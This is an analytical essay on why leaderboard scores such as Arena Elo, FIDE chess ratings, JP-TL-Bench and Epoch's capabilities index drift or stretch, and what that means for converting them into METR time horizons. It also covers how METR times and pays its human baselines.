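LMSYS rated the March version of GPT-4 separately from its successor, which replaced it on June 27, 2023, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that a competitor's ability stays fixed. The March version scored nearly 50 points higher, which surprised LMSYS. Arena users may have changed what they asked or how they voted after July. The March version had also left the Arena before newer models joined, so it had never faced them. Or users may have preferred the March version. LMSYS put it back into the Arena, partly to match it directly against its successor, and its win rates held up after 1,000 new votes. This is some evidence of a real preference, although 1,000 votes is a small sample for a gap of this size.

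At least some of the fall in GPT-3.5 Turbo's score must come from the new method, new opponents or new votes, rather than from splitting the model into two versions. In December, the March version got 1,106 and the June version 1,112, both below the combined score of 1,118. If only the split had changed, the combined score should lie between the two.

GPT-4 Turbo's Arena score rose 35 points in less than four months. The model had 7,007 votes in December, so chance would explain roughly 8 points in either direction, and LMSYS announced no change of method that would explain the rest. Over the same months, the Arena's record grew from about 130,000 votes to 511,252, with many new opponents and presumably many new users. At 120 points per doubling, a 35-point gain would lengthen a converted horizon by 22%. But METR's estimate of the model's horizon fell by more than half when METR enlarged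 its task suite, so a single formula would have to convert the higher score into less than half the horizon.

Claude 3 Opus stood 3 points above GPT-4 Turbo in March 2024 and 3 points below it a year later. Its score fell by about 8 points over that year, which isn't obviously noise, because by then it had 202,722 votes and a confidence interval only about 5 points wide. The cause identified in the forum thread was that the program that solves for the ratings had stopped a little early, but running it to a stricter tolerance changed each of the top five scores by less than half a point.

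A falling score is weak evidence that a model has got worse, because the score also depends on the other models in the pool and on what users asked and liked at the time. Anyone can check that the weights of an open model such as Mixtral have not changed. Arena calls human preferences "a moving target", because users' idea of a good answer changes as their expectations rise. An answer that impressed people in 2023 may disappoint someone used to 2026 models.

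However, companies can change the models they host without notice, as LMSYS pointed out, and this could also cause a hosted model's score to fall. The score's history can't show whether this is the cause. To find out, researchers have to run the old and new versions side by side on the same questions, as LMSYS did with GPT-4.

### Adjusting for style

Adjusting for style changes some models' scores much more than others'. For each battle, LMSYS adds to the regression the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. It divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as a small difference and 20 against 40 as a large one. The regression estimates how much each difference helps an answer win, and the models' scores exclude those effects.

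Response length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. With the adjustment, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th place, while GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. LMSYS warned that the adjustment can also remove some real quality, since an answer may be long because it contains useful reasoning.

The adjustment can also shift the whole scale, because the reference model's score is fixed. If the reference model writes shorter answers than most, the adjustment raises it relative to the others, so their scores fall.

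The leaderboard from about March 2025 still used unadjusted scores and gave the adjusted rank in a separate column. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking ranked 15th by unadjusted score and 4th by adjusted score. In August 2025 Arena announced that the leaderboard for search models would use the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit by default while it studied how style works there, which suggests that adjusted scores had become the default elsewhere. Fitting one line through published scores from before and after the change mixes two quantities. The adjusted scores are probably the better choice for a conversion to hours, because METR's scoring programs give no credit for headings, but the older leaderboards don't list them.

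### Retired models and unequal sampling

Under its current policy, Arena can retire a model that is no longer available, has a newer version in the same series, or has been beaten by cheaper models from several companies. It publishes a list of retired models. Retiring a model doesn't delete its votes. Arena explained in August 2025 that battles involving models missing from the leaderboard still enter the calculation, because they provide information about the models that remain.

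A retired model collects no new votes, so its record covers only the opponents and users of its own period. Its score can still move, because its old opponents' scores move and the operators change the calculation. It is connected to the newest models only through a chain of intermediate models, and since odds don't multiply exactly along such a chain, the error can grow with its length. Retirement mainly affects the retired models themselves, which include many of the early models for which METR has horizons, so they would supply the points at one end of any fitted line.

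In July 2025 Arena improved the reweighting that corrects for unequal sampling, giving less weight to the kinds of battles that occur more often. The new weights widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties in the rankings. According to Arena's policy, the reweighting means that scores "remain unbiased" whatever sampling probabilities it sets.

That claim holds only if the Bradley–Terry model is right, since otherwise each mix of match-ups gives somewhat different scores. The weights stop Arena's choice of sampling rates from moving the scores, but they can't stop the scores from moving because the list of models has grown. The leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22 had 427 models.

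### Which votes count

Arena has also become stricter about the votes it uses. The changelog has these entries for the text leaderboard:

| Date | Change | Effect that Arena reported |
|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2025 | Limits on votes from often-repeated prompts | Removes about 10% of votes |
| July 14, 2025 | Removal of chats in which the user tries to find out which model is answering | Removes less than 4% of votes |
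| September 8, 2025 | Removal of requests for images sent to text models by mistake | None given |
| September 17, 2025 | Removal of votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns | None given |
| January 13, 2026 | A new pipeline that applies the filters more consistently to all votes | Minimal changes in rankings; larger swings for models with few votes |

These filters change the mix of prompts and voters, which can stretch the scale even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose 5% of votes come from people who click at random. A model that is really 200 points better than its opponent wins 76% of the other votes but only about 75% of all votes, so the measured gap is 188 points. A real gap of 400 points shrinks to about 361. Removing the random voters restores the full gaps, so models far above the reference rise, models far below it fall, and few models change rank. A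 conversion into hours fitted before the filter would then give horizons that are too long for the top models. Arena has said that rankings changed minimally, but the scale could still have stretched.

The website's design also affects scores. Since an update on May 27, 2025, users can continue a conversation after voting, with the winning answer passed as context to two newly chosen models. LMArena found that about 70% of votes are the first in a conversation, and that one conversation had 118 votes. Counting later votes as well as first votes lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and noticeably raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell much less in second votes when the earlier answer had also come from a Gemini model. Some models may be better at continuing conversations started by related models,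 or users who have just chosen a Gemini answer may prefer similar answers.

On May 12, 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that start within direct chats, where a user talks to one chosen model. Since March, it had been turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. The questions in these battles are longer and harder, involve more coding and more detailed instructions, and follow an earlier conversation. Arena also said it would gradually add the votes from March to May, which might slightly shift the scores of models active in those months.

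The new votes had two biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, much as it had done for style, to keep the biases out of the models' scores. The second correction matters more for comparisons between models, because without it the bias would have helped the companies whose models people choose most often for direct chats.

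Converted battles also differ from ordinary ones in having no ties, because Arena discards a converted battle when the user skips the vote. In an ordinary battle, a tie counts as half a win for each model, which pulls their scores together. If the better model wins 64% of the decided votes, the gap is 100 points without ties and 74 points when a quarter of all votes are ties. Adding converted battles should therefore widen the gaps somewhat. The corrections for the two biases don't remove this effect, and Arena hasn't published its size.

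Someone who wants to predict METR's horizons might prefer the leaderboard for coding questions, since METR's tasks are mostly about software, but that category has shifted too. In October 2025 Arena removed prompts that only looked like code, such as text with formatting marks, and applied the new rule to old votes as well. Similarly, Arena's analysis of the 2025 data shows that the share of prompts labelled as instruction following dropped largely because Arena had switched to a stricter AI model for labelling.

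Harder questions separate the models more. When Arena introduced its Expert leaderboard in November 2025, based on the 5.5% of prompts that need the most expertise, it reported larger gaps between models. On the main leaderboard, the gaps at the top have become very small. In the edition of November 22, 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 from February has 1,503 points, Claude Fable 5 from June has 1,504, Fable 5.1 from September has 1,502, and Opus 5.5, also from September, has 1,507. Any reasonable conversion would give these models nearly the same horizon. Yet if horizons at the frontier double every 3.6 months, as The Information reported, they nearly quadrupled between February and September. Perhaps users asking everyday questions can no longer tell such models apart, or perhaps they can but don't care about the difference.

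### A recomputed score and scores without voters

On July 12, 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. This dropped the votes from the model's first weeks on these leaderboards, which it had joined in the middle of June. Arena gave no reason in the changelog. The correction has at most small effects on the scores of the model's opponents. The changelog entry doesn't include the text leaderboard, where Fable 5's score is presumably still based on all its votes.

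AutoEval affects new models for a short time by giving them a score before people have voted on them. It went live on July 30, 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena trained a reward model, an AI model that predicts which answer people will prefer, on millions of past votes. To rate a new model, Arena has it answer real prompts from the live site that already have answers, and the reward model estimates the probability that a user would prefer each answer. These estimates then enter the usual calculation together with human votes for all the other models. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough human votes have arrived.

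Arena tested the method with a reward model trained on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The AutoEval and human-vote rankings had a correlation above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the confidence intervals of the human ones. In pairs of models more than 15 points apart, AutoEval always picked the better one. The rank correlation doesn't help much in converting scores into hours, because it would be just as high if AutoEval had made every gap half as large. The match with the confidence intervals is better evidence, since it limits how far the scale could have shifted or stretched. A reward model trained on past votes can miss a change in voters' taste, so a conversion should use the human scores when they exist.

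### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A company can also influence its own score by choosing what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* audits the Arena using about two million battles, some from published votes and some collected by the researchers themselves. The battles involved 243 models from 42 companies and groups between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers came from several universities and institutes and from Cohere, whose own models compete in the Arena.

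*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly objected to private testing, which let a few companies enter many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. In a simulation, choosing the best of many versions raised a score by 100 points or more. They also submitted identical copies of their own model and got different scores.

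"The Leaderboard Illusion" also criticized how the Arena sampled and retired models. It estimated that the Arena showed models from Google and OpenAI so often that each company received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. It found that 205 of the 243 models had silently stopped appearing in battles, and that this happened more to open models than to proprietary ones. It also argued that the data is valuable, because a model trained on more of it won up to 112% more often on Arena-style questions.

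Arena disputed most of this in its reply. It said that its rules on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The 112% gain came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions where an AI model, not human voters, judges the answers. The identical copies scored 1,069 and 1,054 with overlapping confidence intervals, which is what chance would produce. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, and said it does so to give users a better experience.

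Arena replied that the 100-point gain came from a simulation that drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and that a wider curve produces a larger gain. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for when all the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 such scores will on average be about 14 points too high. If a third of the votes are ties, which reduce the randomness, it will be about 12 points too high. With only 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, it would be 20 to 25 points too high. At 120 points per doubling, an 11-point error lengthens a converted horizon by 7%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

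But voters usually like some of the versions a company tests more than others. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, the best of 50 will be about 90 points above their average, and that gain will remain as new votes come in. Arena considers the gain legitimate because users do like that version best, and this is reasonable for a leaderboard that measures preferences.

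A company that picks the friendliest of several equally capable versions of a model raises the model's Arena score without lengthening its time horizon. The gain depends on how many versions the company tried and how much they differed, so a formula with one offset for all models can't correct for it. The published score would convert into too long a horizon.

Arena has since tightened its rules on unreleased models. In its reply it promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The "preliminary" label it introduced in September 2025 is broader, covering any model that a company tests anonymously and then releases, until enough new votes arrive. A company that announces a model early through the Arena must also confirm in writing that the version on the site is identical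 to the one it will release. These rules address lucky scores and swapped models, but companies can still choose the version that voters like best.

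## Attempts to hold a rating scale still, from chess to fixed reference models

Chess organisers have worried about drifting ratings for far longer than Arena has. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted Arpad Elo's system around 1970, and many players believe that ratings have been inflating ever since. Regan, Macieja and Haworth explain in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that this belief can mean two different things.

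In 1981 Anatoly Karpov led the chess rating list with 2,695, and thirty years later 45 players had 2,700 or more. This is clearly inflation if a rating stands for a place in the world ranking, but if it stands for a level of skill, there may simply be more strong players. Anyone converting ratings into another quantity needs them to stand for skill, and game results can't ensure this because they don't determine the zero point.

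### How points enter and leave a chess pool

Games between players with the same K leave the pool's total points unchanged, but the total changes when people join or leave. Someone who joins at 1,500 and retires at 1,900 has taken 400 points from the remaining players, while someone who retires at 1,400 has left them 100. Since most people get better after taking up chess, the remaining players would probably lose points even if everybody entered at the right rating.

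FIDE counters this by giving juniors a K of 40, while adults commonly have 20. A junior who beats such an adult gains twice as many points as the adult loses, which adds points to the pool. This doesn't help when two juniors play each other, because one gains only what the other loses, even though both may be improving. Under Chess Scotland's rules, two equally rated juniors who draw both gain points.

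In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE for many years, puts most of the blame on newcomers' first ratings. He argues that many newcomers are underrated from the start, so they take points from other players without improving. Between 2010 and 2013 this did little harm. Almost half of all first ratings fell between 1,600 and 1,899, and the newcomers who started too low roughly balanced those who started too high. Players who started between 1,100 and 1,199 gained 22 points on average in their first 15 games, while those who started above 2,000 lost points.

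FIDE then lowered the minimum rating to 1,000, and from 2015 it became easier to get a first rating. The most common first ratings fell to between 1,000 and 1,199, where newcomers gain the most points. Their opponents lost points, became slightly underrated themselves, and took points from the next people they played.

The pandemic made this worse, because young players kept improving online while their official ratings stood still. Regan (2023), in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, gives the example of Velpula Sarayu, an Indian player with an official rating of 1,845. Regan's formula for the missing months put her at 2,398, and a version that allows for the slower average progress of teenage women put her at 2,224. Whatever the result, each master who played her ended up about 5 points lower than if she had been rated fairly. A master who played a dozen such opponents could end up 50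 points lower.

### Checking ratings against the moves

Game results can't show whether the ratings of a whole pool of players have drifted. To detect such drift, *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) compared players' ratings with the quality of their moves, as judged by a chess program.

Regan and Haworth collected over 6,000 games from 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09 in which both players were rated within about 10 points of a round hundred, such as 2,400. They excluded the first eight turns, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. The program Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 possible moves in each remaining position, looking 13 half-moves ahead, which took six to eight hours of processor time per game.

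Their model gives each possible move a probability, which falls as the move's evaluation drops below that of the best move. It describes a player by sensitivity, which is how small a difference between moves the player notices, and consistency, which is how reliably the player avoids clearly worse moves. Both were nearly the same in all three periods for players with the same rating. Players near 2,400 chose the program's first move 51.7% of the time in the late 1970s, 51.9% in the early 1990s and 51.8% in the late 2000s. Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no inflation, and possibly some deflation.

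With Macieja, a Polish grandmaster, they then turned move quality into an Elo figure. They fitted a straight line through the 2006–09 data and used it to rate the older groups:

| Official rating | Rating by moves, 1976–79 | Rating by moves, 1991–94 | Rating by moves, 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 2,647 | 2,639 | 2,611 |
| 2,500 | 2,559 | 2,482 | 2,510 |
| 2,400 | 2,397 | 2,396 | 2,422 |
| 2,300 | 2,277 | 2,237 | 2,293 |

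Inflation would make the older players look better than modern players with the same rating. Both older groups do look better at 2,600, as does the 1976–79 group at 2,500, but the 1991–94 group at 2,500 and all the older groups at 2,400 and 2,300 look somewhat worse. Each figure has a 95% interval of about 40 to 60 points either way, so the check rules out a large drift over thirty years but could fail to detect one of 30 or 40 points. If the horizon doubled every 120 points, a 40-point drift would change a converted horizon by about 26%.

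Regan and colleagues found the same stability in tournaments. In 57,610 games since 1970, the average error at a given tournament strength did not grow. They also showed that the number of master-level players grew along a smooth curve that can be explained without rating inflation. This second result is weaker evidence, because the curve has three adjustable constants and could probably also fit slow, steady inflation.

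The method can also compare two pools that rarely mix. At the 2011 Canadian Open, the 115 players who had both kinds of rating averaged 2,139 on FIDE's list and 2,211 on the Canadian one. Based on their moves, the method rated them at 2,203. FIDE's ratings were therefore about 60 to 70 points too low for these players, probably because they had few chances to play in FIDE events.

The program's evaluations serve the same purpose here as the baseliners' minutes in METR's horizons, since they do not depend on who else is in the pool. But they are not a perfectly fixed standard. Regan acknowledges that the current version of the model builds in the ratings of 2010 to 2019, the period of its training games. The model can detect drift from that decade's scale, but the scale itself came from FIDE, including any stretch it already had.

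### FIDE's one-off adjustment

Regan and Haworth's comparison over time only covered players rated 2,200 and above, but the scale was most distorted among lower-rated players. In five years of games up to 2023, players with a 200-point advantage scored 68%, which corresponds to a gap of about 131 points. FIDE's table predicted 76%. Judging by their results against opponents rated near 1,400, players rated near 1,000 and near 2,000 were less than 600 points apart. Sonas concluded that between 1,000 and 2,000 the real differences were about 60% of the published ones.

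This is a stretch of the scale, which game results can reveal. The evidence for a general fall at the top is less direct. Every January from 2010 on, between 20,000 and 21,000 players had a rating of 2,200 or more, while the number of lower-rated players grew greatly. Sonas takes this as a sign that masters were losing rating points too. It might also mean that the new players were less likely than earlier ones to become masters, though it would be odd if almost none had done so in over a decade.

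On March 1, 2024, FIDE raised every rating below 2,000 by this formula:

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2,000 − old rating)

FIDE raised players at 1,000 to 1,400 and players at 1,600 to 1,760, and gave no points to players at 2,000 or above. About 350,000 players gained points and close to 70,000 did not, according to Chess.com's *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*. The change shrank every rating gap below 2,000 to 60% of its old size. Players at 1,600 and 1,800, for example, moved to 1,760 and 1,880. That lowered the stronger player's predicted score from 76% to 67%, close to what such players had been scoring.

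A formula fitted in February 2024 to convert FIDE ratings into another measure would have been wrong for 85% of players in March, by between a fraction of a point and 400 points. Changing its offset would not have fixed it, because it needed a new slope below 2,000 and the old slope above.

Regan's data on moves support the size of the correction. In games from before the pandemic, the share of moves that match the program's first choice rises in a straight line with rating from about 2,000 upwards, but bends below that. Extending the straight line downwards suggests that players rated 1,000 were playing at a level of almost 1,400. Another measure of move quality gives 1,335. Regan wanted FIDE to go further and reset all ratings using such measures, which would have given the whole list a zero point outside the pool.

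To slow the return of the problem, FIDE raised the minimum rating to 1,400 and changed the calculation of first ratings (FIDE, *New rating regulations come into force*, 2024). The new calculation adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1,800 to each newcomer's results, which pulls extreme first ratings towards the middle. Sonas had replayed the games of 2022 and 2023 as if the adjustment had happened in January 2022. In this simulation, the adjustment removed about two thirds of the gap between predicted and actual scores, and the rest remained mainly because ratings above 2,000 had not changed.

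The early results were mixed. *FIDE rating changes* (vladchess, 2024) looked at the rating lists seven months after the change. Players who got a first rating during 2023 had averaged 1,331, which becomes 1,599 under the formula. Those who got one after the change averaged 1,571, so newcomers were if anything entering lower than before. Players aged 20 to 38, whose strength should be fairly stable, had lost 3 points on average. vladchess warns against reading much into seven months of results, but *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) still found ratings above 2,000 falling in June 2025.

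FIDE has kept changing the rules since then. Its 400-point rule treats any larger rating gap as 400 points, so a favourite's predicted score never exceeds 92%. In October 2025 FIDE removed this protection for players rated 2,650 and above (Chess.com, *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*). In November 2026 it began to count faster games, with an hour per player plus 30 seconds a move, towards standard ratings (Hindustan Times, *Shorter time controls to be eligible for standard ratings, norms*). The first change affects how top players gain and lose points, and the second affects which skill the rating measures.

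### Chess programs and the human scale

*Playing Strength*, a page on the Chess Programming wiki, explains that rating lists for chess programs infer a program's strength from its results against other players or programs. A list built only from games between programs therefore has an arbitrary zero point, as the Arena does. Putting its ratings on the human scale requires games between programs and rated people, or some other estimate of how the two scales correspond. The page also notes that relative strength does not carry over exactly from one speed of play to another.

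Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka 3 played at between 2,650 and 2,700 when it looked 13 half-moves ahead, the setting they used. They based this on the judgment of Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped design the program, that it would play at about 2,750 when it looked 14 half-moves ahead. Strong human players have ratings in this range, so people could in principle have checked the estimate by playing against the program.

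The strongest programs are now far beyond that range. Regan and colleagues argue that if a player rated 2,800 can draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, the opponent's rating must be below about 3,600. One draw in fifty is a score of 1%, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 points. They also fitted a straight line relating move quality to rating, which put perfect play at 3,571. Regan's later lines, based on different measures and a stronger program, put it at about 4,000 or 5,400. The measures agree fairly well for human players, whose ratings stop near 2,800, but beyond that the estimate depends mostly on which line one extends.

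### Twenty frozen reference systems

Evaluators of language models can store a model's answers and use them as opponents forever, which chess federations cannot do with players. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) does this for translation between Japanese and English. Lin and Lensenmayer work at Shisa.AI, which builds models for these two languages and needed to know whether each new version translated better than the last.

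Lin and Lensenmayer started from nearly 200 models and chose 20 as permanent opponents, or anchors, with win rates spread fairly evenly from about 2% to 96%. Each candidate model translates 70 texts, 34 into Japanese and 36 into English. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each translation with the stored translations from all 20 anchors, which makes 1,400 comparisons and costs about $7. Lin and Lensenmayer then fit a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons together with about 14,000 older ones among the anchors.

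Each fit contains only one candidate, so a new model can't change any score that an earlier candidate already has. This removes the main cause of drift in a shared pool. The scores remain comparable only if three conditions hold:

- the set of anchors and their stored translations has the same version number;
- the judge is the same model, with the same prompt and the same settings;
- the same code turns the judgments into scores.

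If Google withdraws Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, nobody can add a score to the existing scale. For smaller changes, the version number shows how comparable scores remain. A patch, such as a corrected data error, leaves them comparable, a minor version keeps them roughly comparable, and a major version starts a new scale. The judge is also one of the 20 anchors and may favour translations by its own model family. Lin and Lensenmayer had bilingual reviewers check some of the texts, and the reviewers also preferred the Gemini models, but this check doesn't measure the size of any bias.

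The published score runs from 0 to 10. It takes a candidate's log-strength, subtracts the average log-strength in the fit, and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve:

score = 10 / (1 + e^−(log-strength − average))

The curve makes scores almost useless for measuring distances at the top of the scale, though they are easy to read in the middle. For translation into Japanese, the preview versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro both score 9.99. They win 97.3% and 97.5% of their comparisons, a difference of roughly one defeat in 680. A published 9.99 can stand for anything from 9.985 to 9.995, which is a range of about 190 Elo points once the curve is undone. In the middle of the scale, a hundredth of a point covers less than one Elo point. The unrounded log-strengths are a better basis for converting these scores into hours, but even those rest on fewer than 20 defeats.

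### What a distant reference costs

A fixed opponent becomes less informative as models pull away from it, whichever scale the evaluators print. For n votes between two models, with a chance p that the stronger one wins, the standard error of the measured gap in Elo points is

173.7 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

The product p × (1 − p) is largest for an even match and shrinks towards zero as the result becomes certain. With 1,000 votes, the formula gives:

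| True gap | Stronger model wins | Expected losses in 1,000 votes | Standard error, in points | Horizon error from one standard error, at 120 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 11 | 7% |
| 200 | 76% | 240 | 13 | 8% |
| 400 | 91% | 91 | 19 | 12% |
| 600 | 97% | 31 | 32 | 20% |
| 800 | 99% | 10 | 55 | 38% |

At an 800-point gap, the estimate from 1,000 votes depends on about ten defeats, and chance could easily add or remove three. An evaluator would need about 25,000 votes at that gap to match the precision of 1,000 votes in an even match.

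Random clicking by voters compresses rating gaps, especially large ones, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this. If 1% of voters click at random, a gap of 200 points shrinks by less than 3, but a gap of 800 shrinks by about 70. A scale with a weak reference model therefore tends to compress the ratings at the top, where the newest models are.

The anchors in JP-TL-Bench cover a wide range of ability, which delays this problem but can't prevent it. Once a candidate beats nearly all of them, only the few strongest still provide much information about its ability. Lin and Lensenmayer could add stronger anchors, but their rules would then require a new version and a new calibration. On the Arena, the reference model is about 390 points behind the leaders. New models there mostly meet other strong models, so the Arena infers their distance from the reference through a chain of comparisons.

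### Chaining through intermediate models

Chaining means measuring a large gap in steps. If the new model is 400 points above an intermediate model, and the intermediate model is 400 above the old reference, the new model is 800 above the reference. If the errors in the steps are independent, their squares add, so two steps with a standard error of 19 points each give a total standard error of about 27 points.

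The best number of steps depends on the supply of votes. For an 800-point gap:

| Steps | Gap per step | Standard error with 1,000 votes in all | Standard error with 1,000 votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 400 | 38 | 27 |
| 4 | 200 | 51 | 26 |
| 8 | 100 | 92 | 32 |

With a fixed total number of votes, two steps are best here, because more steps leave too few votes for each. Even with 1,000 votes for every step, eight steps do worse than four. A real leaderboard has many overlapping chains and is more precise than any single chain, but the same trade-off applies.

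Chaining also assumes that odds multiply from step to step. Boubdir and colleagues warn that transitive rankings can be unreliable without votes on every pair of models. When the assumption fails, the errors all go in the same direction, so they add up without canceling. In the earlier example, a mix of easy and hard questions let the better model win 64% of the time against any weaker one. Eight such steps would put the best and worst models 800 points apart, although the best would win only 64% of direct battles with the worst, which is a gap of 100 points. Real models are not that extreme, but the confidence intervals would not include this error, because they only measure random variation in the votes.

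Chess has weak links of this kind between countries, because most players compete at home and only the few who travel connect their national pool to the others. vladchess found large differences in first ratings between countries, with especially low ones in India, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan, and an independent rating system also indicated that players there were underrated. Ghita, in *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, claims that a rating of 2,000 in Europe could equal 1,700 in Asia. The article promotes Ghita's book and the figure is probably near the extreme, but the 60 to 70 points found at the Canadian Open show that the effect is real.

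Error also accumulates each time an operator replaces an old reference model. Suppose the operator changes the reference once a year and measures each new one against the old one with a standard error of 11 points. After four changes, the link back to the original has a standard error of about 22 points, and every model rated since then shares the same error. At 120 points per doubling, an error of that size would make all recent horizons about 14% too long or too short compared with the early ones.

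### A scale pinned to two models

The Epoch Capabilities Index rates models against benchmarks instead of opponents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, chrisg777's reading notes on Epoch's method, describes it as close to item response theory. The index estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and its curve predicts a model's overall percentage score on a benchmark, not each right or wrong answer.

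This lets Epoch compare models from very different periods, even if the older one fails every modern benchmark and the newer one solves every old benchmark. Models from the years in between, which took both kinds, connect the two. Shared benchmarks again link the models in a chain, but when two models both score 99% on a benchmark, their scores give very little information about the distance between them.

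As in item response theory generally, the fit does not determine where zero falls. If each benchmark also has its own steepness, the fit does not determine the size of a point either, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch then has to set both by convention. It apparently puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which would make one index point a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

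Pinning two models hides changes in their own estimates and passes them on to everyone else. Take an invented edition of the index in which the raw capabilities are 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3 for GPT-5, so that each raw unit is worth 10 points. A newer model with a raw capability of 4 gets 160, and an old one with 0 gets 120. In the next edition, Epoch adds some benchmarks on which GPT-5 does poorly, and its raw capability falls to 2.8 while all the others stay the same. Each raw unit is now worth 11.1 points:

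| Model | Raw capability, first edition | Index, first edition | Raw capability, second edition | Index, second edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 120 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 130 | 1 | 130 |
| Model between the pins | 2 | 140 | 2 | 141.1 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 150 | 2.8 | 150 |
| Newer model | 4 | 160 | 4 | 163.3 |

Only GPT-5's results changed, but its index stays at 150 and the unpinned models' scores move instead. The newer model moves most because it is furthest from the lower pin, whose results did not change. New frontier models are always beyond the upper pin, so this affects their scores most. A conversion fitted to one edition of the index should only take scores from that edition, and this also applies to Epoch's own comparison of the index with METR's horizons.

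The choice of benchmarks also matters because a single capability score averages over different kinds of ability. According to chrisg777, Epoch's researchers traced a pattern in their prediction errors to a second kind of ability, which they nicknamed "Claudiness" and which means being good at code and bad at everything else. Adding coding benchmarks raises the scores of models with this profile, and adding other benchmarks lowers them. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so in every edition of the index, a coding specialist could well have a longer horizon than its score predicts.

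## Who the human baseliners are and how their times are counted

METR sets its zero point by how long people take to complete tasks, so it needs no reference model. It had to decide whom to time, how to pay them and which of their times to count, and different choices would have changed every model's horizon.

### Recruitment and pay

Most of the human times come from HCAST, a METR collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in the original suite. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Witkin, summarizes the HCAST team's account of its baseliners. The team recruited 140 people, mainly through METR employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities, and they made 563 attempts, about four each. Kwa and colleagues report an average of about five years of relevant experience, with software engineers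 having more than the other specialists.

METR's baseliners know their field but not the project, so METR likens them to new hires or freelance contractors. It acknowledges that their times are probably longer than a professional would need for similar work in their usual job. Baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can spot cheating, and it discards attempts in which someone used a forbidden AI tool.

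The HCAST team paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners had spent on it. The fastest person also received the full rate multiplied by the same average. Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards slow work, since only one person per task can win the speed bonus. Take a baseliner on $80 an hour and a task with an average time of four hours:

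| Outcome | Pay for the task | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 6 hours | $640 | $107 |
| Succeeds in 4 hours, but someone else is faster | $480 | $120 |
| Succeeds in 3 hours and is the fastest | $720 | $240 |
| Gives up after 1 hour | $80 | $80 |

Slow work pays more per task, as Witkin argues, but less per hour, so it only attracts people with no other task to move on to. Anyone else does best by finishing quickly, and by quitting early when a task looks hopeless. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors in their own data had a reason to guess or give up and go where they expected to earn more. Working slowly would make the recorded times too long, while quitting makes them too short by removing slow people from the record. To find out which effect is larger, METR would have to time a second group on the same tasks under different pay.

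### Three ways of setting a task's length

The original suite combines three sets of tasks, and METR set their lengths differently:

| Tasks | Human time | Who did them | How METR set the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 single-step tasks | 1 to 30 seconds | METR's own employees | Three or four timed answers per task, with the clock starting after the general instructions |
| 97 HCAST tasks | 1 minute to 30 hours | Contractors | Geometric mean of the successful attempts, including time spent reading the instructions |
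| 7 machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 8 hours | Contractors | Fixed at eight hours; a model has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours |

The eight hours in the last row are a time limit, not a measured time. These contractors could also use AI tools, which may have raised the score that models must reach.

METR built a separate timer for the shortest tasks because its usual setup adds a few seconds to tens of seconds, which is longer than many of these tasks take. The contractors' times still include this kind of overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A recorded time of ten minutes could therefore include only two and a half to seven and a half minutes of actual work.

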